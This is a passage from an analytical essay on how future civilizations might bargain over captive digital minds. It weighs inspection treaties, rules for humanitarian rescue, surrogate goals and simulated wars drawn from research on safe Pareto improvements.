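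Suppose B registers 1,000 computing sites and tortures minds at ten of them. If inspectors open 100 sites at random each year, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten in the first year and a 99.5% chance within five years. The treaty could also require B to leave a deposit of resources under joint control. If B valued the abuse at 10 units and faced a 65% chance of losing the deposit, any deposit worth more than about 15.4 units would make B's expected loss greater than its gain, so deterring the abuse would not require an attack.

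This design leaves unprotected every mind whose mistreatment isn't on the list, including victims of abuses that nobody had imagined when the treaty was signed. It fails if B runs its victims at sites it never registered, or if B would forfeit any deposit to make them suffer. B's inhabitants a million years later will not have consented to the treaty, and a weak civilization may have signed only because it would otherwise have received no territory. A treaty that all parties can revise together would help with new kinds of abuse, but a host that benefits from an omission from the list would have a reason to block the revision.

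### Rescue without helping rebels

Insurers reduce moral hazard by making customers bear part of a loss. A car insurer, for example, pays only above a fixed amount. Kuperman asks whether rescuers could similarly wait until a certain number of people had died. Kosovo seems to have had an informal version of this. An Albanian negotiator recalled a foreign diplomat telling him that no permanent diplomatic presence would come before five thousand deaths. But rebels may accept that many deaths, especially when the victims are other people. Rescuers could also always give rebels slightly less help than they need to win. They in effect tried this in Bosnia, but the Muslim leaders kept fighting in the hope of more help, which eventually came.

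Kuperman proposes four rules. Outsiders shouldn't intervene for rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate or, in a later version, the state has targeted civilians. They should deliver food, shelter and medicine in ways that help rebels as little as possible. They should spend heavily on persuading governments to meet the legitimate demands of peaceful groups. And they shouldn't force a government to give up power or territory until the outsiders' own troops are in place to protect people from its revenge.

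The third rule is the most appealing, because outsiders have often done the opposite. NATO countries largely ignored Kosovo's peaceful Albanian movement for eight years, then spent billions of dollars after the KLA began shooting. In Darfur, one group published its grievances in 2000, three years before the rebellion, and Kuperman thinks outsiders should have pressed Sudan to address them then. He admits that governments are rarely willing to act before there are pictures of violence.

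These rules reduce the temptation to start a hopeless revolt, but they leave civilians unprotected if rebels fight anyway and the state keeps its retaliation just below the threshold for intervention. Somebody also has to judge whether retaliation is "grossly disproportionate", and Kuperman's most obvious candidate is the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a decision.

Withholding help from rebels does no harm to digital minds that can't rebel. Digital workers who can strike are a harder case, because if A treats a strike as rebellion, it punishes them for using perhaps the only form of protest they have. The rule about placing troops first would be very restrictive, since A would need forces beside B before making any serious demand, and B would probably see their arrival as an attack. A treaty between planets might allow peacekeepers to live nearby, but between stars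 the rule comes close to a ban on coercion.

### Judging each case as it comes

A could instead declare no right and decide each case separately. Conquerors would have no declared right to misuse, and blackmailers would learn less about how much A cares. A could also decline a hopeless war without damaging the credibility of a general promise. Kuperman thinks the inconsistency of past interventions had an accidental benefit, because no group could be sure of rescue. Decisive help reached Kosovo after about 2,000 deaths but reached Bosnia only after about 100,000. He warns that uniform standards might encourage more revolts.

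But uncertainty prevents revolts only if people think rescue is unlikely. With the earlier illustrative numbers, any chance of rescue between 10.5% and 50% encouraged revolts without deterring massacres. To avoid this, A would have to help fewer than about one group in ten, so the safest version of this design would protect few groups.

Decisions made in an emergency can also be poor. Recchia reports that American defence officials later described intervening in Libya as "an intelligence light decision". And if A stays silent, it loses its best chance to stop B before B creates victims.

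### Making failed talks less destructive

These designs are mostly meant to prevent A from fighting when it shouldn't. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) try to make a breakdown in bargaining less harmful. They look for safe Pareto improvements, which must leave nobody worse off, however the parties would originally have bargained.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. By default, both commissions will raise armies, because a country without one is open to invasion. If both then demand the desert, they will fight a terrible war. The parliaments can agree to change the commissions' instructions so that each commission may send only a political leader, without an army, but must treat a clash between the leaders as if it were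 as bad as war. Each parliament's new instructions apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for Aliceland and the second for Bobbesia.

| | Countries' original payoffs | Commissions' new payoffs | Countries' new payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
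| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choices and the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless clash that leaves each country with a payoff of 1. In every other case nothing changes. The parliaments only have to assume that their commissions will play two games with the same structure in the same way, and will ignore any option that is worse whatever the other side does. They don't have to agree on what is fair or how likely a war was.

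Surrogate goals apply this idea to threats. A could build a negotiator that wants to prevent some harmless event, such as B carving a certain pattern into an asteroid, as much as it wants to prevent the torture of a million minds. It would then give in to a threat to carve the pattern as often as to a threat of torture. In the earlier blackmail example, B lost 1 if it carried out a threat of torture, and making the threat was worth 1.2 to it. If B lost only 0.9 by carving the pattern, that threat would be worth 1.28. B would then threaten to carve the pattern instead, and nobody would suffer if A refused.

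*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* points out that a surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener, unlike a policy of never giving in. But it only works if B believes that the negotiator really cares about the asteroid. It also doesn't protect minds that B mistreats for its own reasons rather than to influence A.

### A simulated war over B's minds

A and B could agree to settle a dispute over those minds by simulating the war and honouring the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this with single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, but notes that such precedents differ in important ways.

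Suppose that B holds a billion minds and that a war would kill a third of them whoever won. As in an earlier example, A insists that B free at least 38% of them, B offers at most 22%, and A has a 30% chance of winning a war. Under the agreement, both sides start from the same positions. If neither gives way, they put accurate data about their forces into a computer that both have inspected, and it works out who would have won. If A would have won, B frees everyone; otherwise, A leaves. The table shows the average results.

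| | Real war | Simulated war |
|---|---|---|
| Minds that B frees | 200 million | 300 million |
| Minds that die | 333 million | 0 |
| Minds that stay captive | 467 million | 700 million |
| Loss to each civilization from fighting | 0.1 | almost 0 |

Neither side has weakened its position, because each faces the same odds as before if talks fail. But they have to agree on how to run the simulation. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that if two sides replace a war with a lottery, one may accept only a lottery with the odds of the real war, while the other insists on an even chance. The simulation must also work without conscious soldiers or captives, or it would create new victims.

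A and B could make a more modest agreement to fight without bombing computers or deleting captives. In one of the Center's examples, one AI demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, they will struggle for control without the device. A similar agreement between A and B would save fewer lives than a simulation, but neither side would have to trust a computer to decide who won.

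### When would both sides agree?

An arrangement that benefits both sides may fail if either fears that accepting it will make the other bargain harder. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this problem using agents that act through computer programs able to read each other's code. Each program contains an original strategy. If these strategies would clash and both programs propose the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Otherwise they follow their original strategies.

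For example, suppose two assistants are arranging a meeting. Their employers prefer different times, but both would rather accept a third time than not meet. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite, the meeting won't happen, but the employers will meet at the third time if both assistants also propose it as a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate like this, provided it is certain that others won't treat it worse for being willing.

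The two sides may still propose different improvements, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list several outcomes it would accept and change the list depending on what the other program does. If we also assume that nobody will punish certain additions to these lists, each side can secure a result at least as good for it as the worst it could get from any efficient deal. A deal is efficient if it can't be improved for one side without hurting the other.

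This guarantee is valuable if war would ruin both sides, but it may not help A and B. Their efficient deals range from freeing nobody to freeing everyone, so the worst of these for either side is complete surrender, worth 0. In the earlier bargaining example, war was worth 0.2 to A and 0.6 to B, so both would get more from fighting than the 0 they are guaranteed. They could still agree to a simulated war, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they would.

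The proof also assumes that both sides commit independently, know what every outcome is worth to the other, and can read each other's programs perfectly. Great distances would make it easier to commit independently, since neither side could see the other's choice in time, but much harder to verify the other side's program.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's approach requires less transparency. The parties first promise to turn each result of a substitute game into a particular real outcome. They then write down their moves in that game and reveal them together. Observers can check afterwards whether the parties kept the promise, without inspecting anyone's mind. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between the parties made such improvements much more common in randomly generated games. But payments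 tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, since each side wanted a larger share of the gain.

### Cheaper wars and higher demands

If failed talks do less damage, A and B may take more risks. In the earlier game of Chicken, each side lost 10 in a clash, and clashes happened about once in 144 games. If a simulated war reduced that loss to 1 and both sides adjusted, each would commit with probability 1/3, so they would clash once in nine games. Clashes would then do more harm overall, because each side's average loss per game would rise from about 0.07 to 0.11. A might also declare a much broader right if it no longer feared having to fight for it.

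The Center's 2026 agenda considers two conditions that might prevent this. The first is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement. The second is that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse. An agent could meet only the first. For example, it might demand 60% whatever its counterpart does, but only because it expects a simulated war. If it had known that its counterpart would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. Researchers don't yet agree whether the second condition is necessary, or know what AI developers would have to do to meet it.

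They also don't know how well the 2024 results hold when one side can announce its commitment first, or when agents judge each other by crude signs. An agent might bargain harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, which would punish those who offer them. One of the programs in the 2024 paper may also offer its fallback too freely, so that a rival has little to lose by demanding more, though the Center thinks this is easy to fix. Timing could also matter, because if A makes its demands before adopting a surrogate goal, whoever sets the demands won't have to care about the surrogate threats those demands provoke.

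Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer another way to keep the parties careful. In their version of Chicken, each side loses 9 if both dare, and the best outcomes are worth a combined 6. The players agree that if both dare, they will switch to one of the best outcomes and pay an outsider 24, the difference between 6 and their combined payoff of −18 from a clash. This leaves them as badly off as a clash would, but nothing is destroyed. In return, the outsider pays them in advance for the chance to receive the 24. If each player dares one time in six, both dare once in 36 games on average, so the outsider should pay up to 24/36, or 2/3, per game.

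Between civilizations, the outsider could be a neighbour, C. But C would then gain whenever A and B failed to agree, and could gain more by spreading rumours of torture. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by assuming that the outsider can't influence the players.

### Could a rescuer honour a simulated defeat?

As with drawing lots instead of fighting, the loser of a simulated war may refuse to accept the result. Its real fleet is undamaged, and fighting is still worth 0.2 to A or 0.6 to B, while honouring a total defeat is worth nothing. The loser of a real war is less able to resist the result because its army is in ruins. A and B would need something else to hold them to a simulated result, such as large deposits or a joint successor that controls enough of both sides' weapons.

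A and B could also simulate 100 separate wars, each over 1% of the captives. If A has a 30% chance of winning each war and the results are independent, it wins between 20 and 40 of them about 98% of the time. Those totals fall inside the original bargaining range, so neither side would gain by fighting a real war instead of accepting them. A would almost certainly free some captives, and neither side would have to honour a total defeat.

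Even so, A's citizens may object to leaving hundreds of millions of captives behind because of a calculation. A's leaders could answer that a real war would probably have ended in defeat too, after killing a third of the captives. That is a good answer for minds doing forced labour. On the earlier illustrative values (100 for a free life, 50 for forced labour, 0 for death and −50 for torture), their prospects are worth about 43 on average in the real war and 65 in the simulated one.

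A simulated war could be good for both civilizations but slightly worse than a real one for minds under torture. Their prospects are worth about −3 in the real war, where some of them die and so escape torture, and −5 in the simulated one. A rescuer that acts for the victims' sake would then have a reason other than pride or sacred values to reject the simulated war.

B could remove that reason with a small concession. In a real war, B would lose a third of the minds it exploits, so it could give something up to avoid one and still be better off. If B promised to move just 3% of its captives from torture to forced labour after winning the simulation, the simulated war would be slightly better for them on average than the real one. A should ask for much more than that, preferably an end to all torture whoever wins. If B agreed to this, A could honour a simulated defeat without leaving anyone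 to be tortured.
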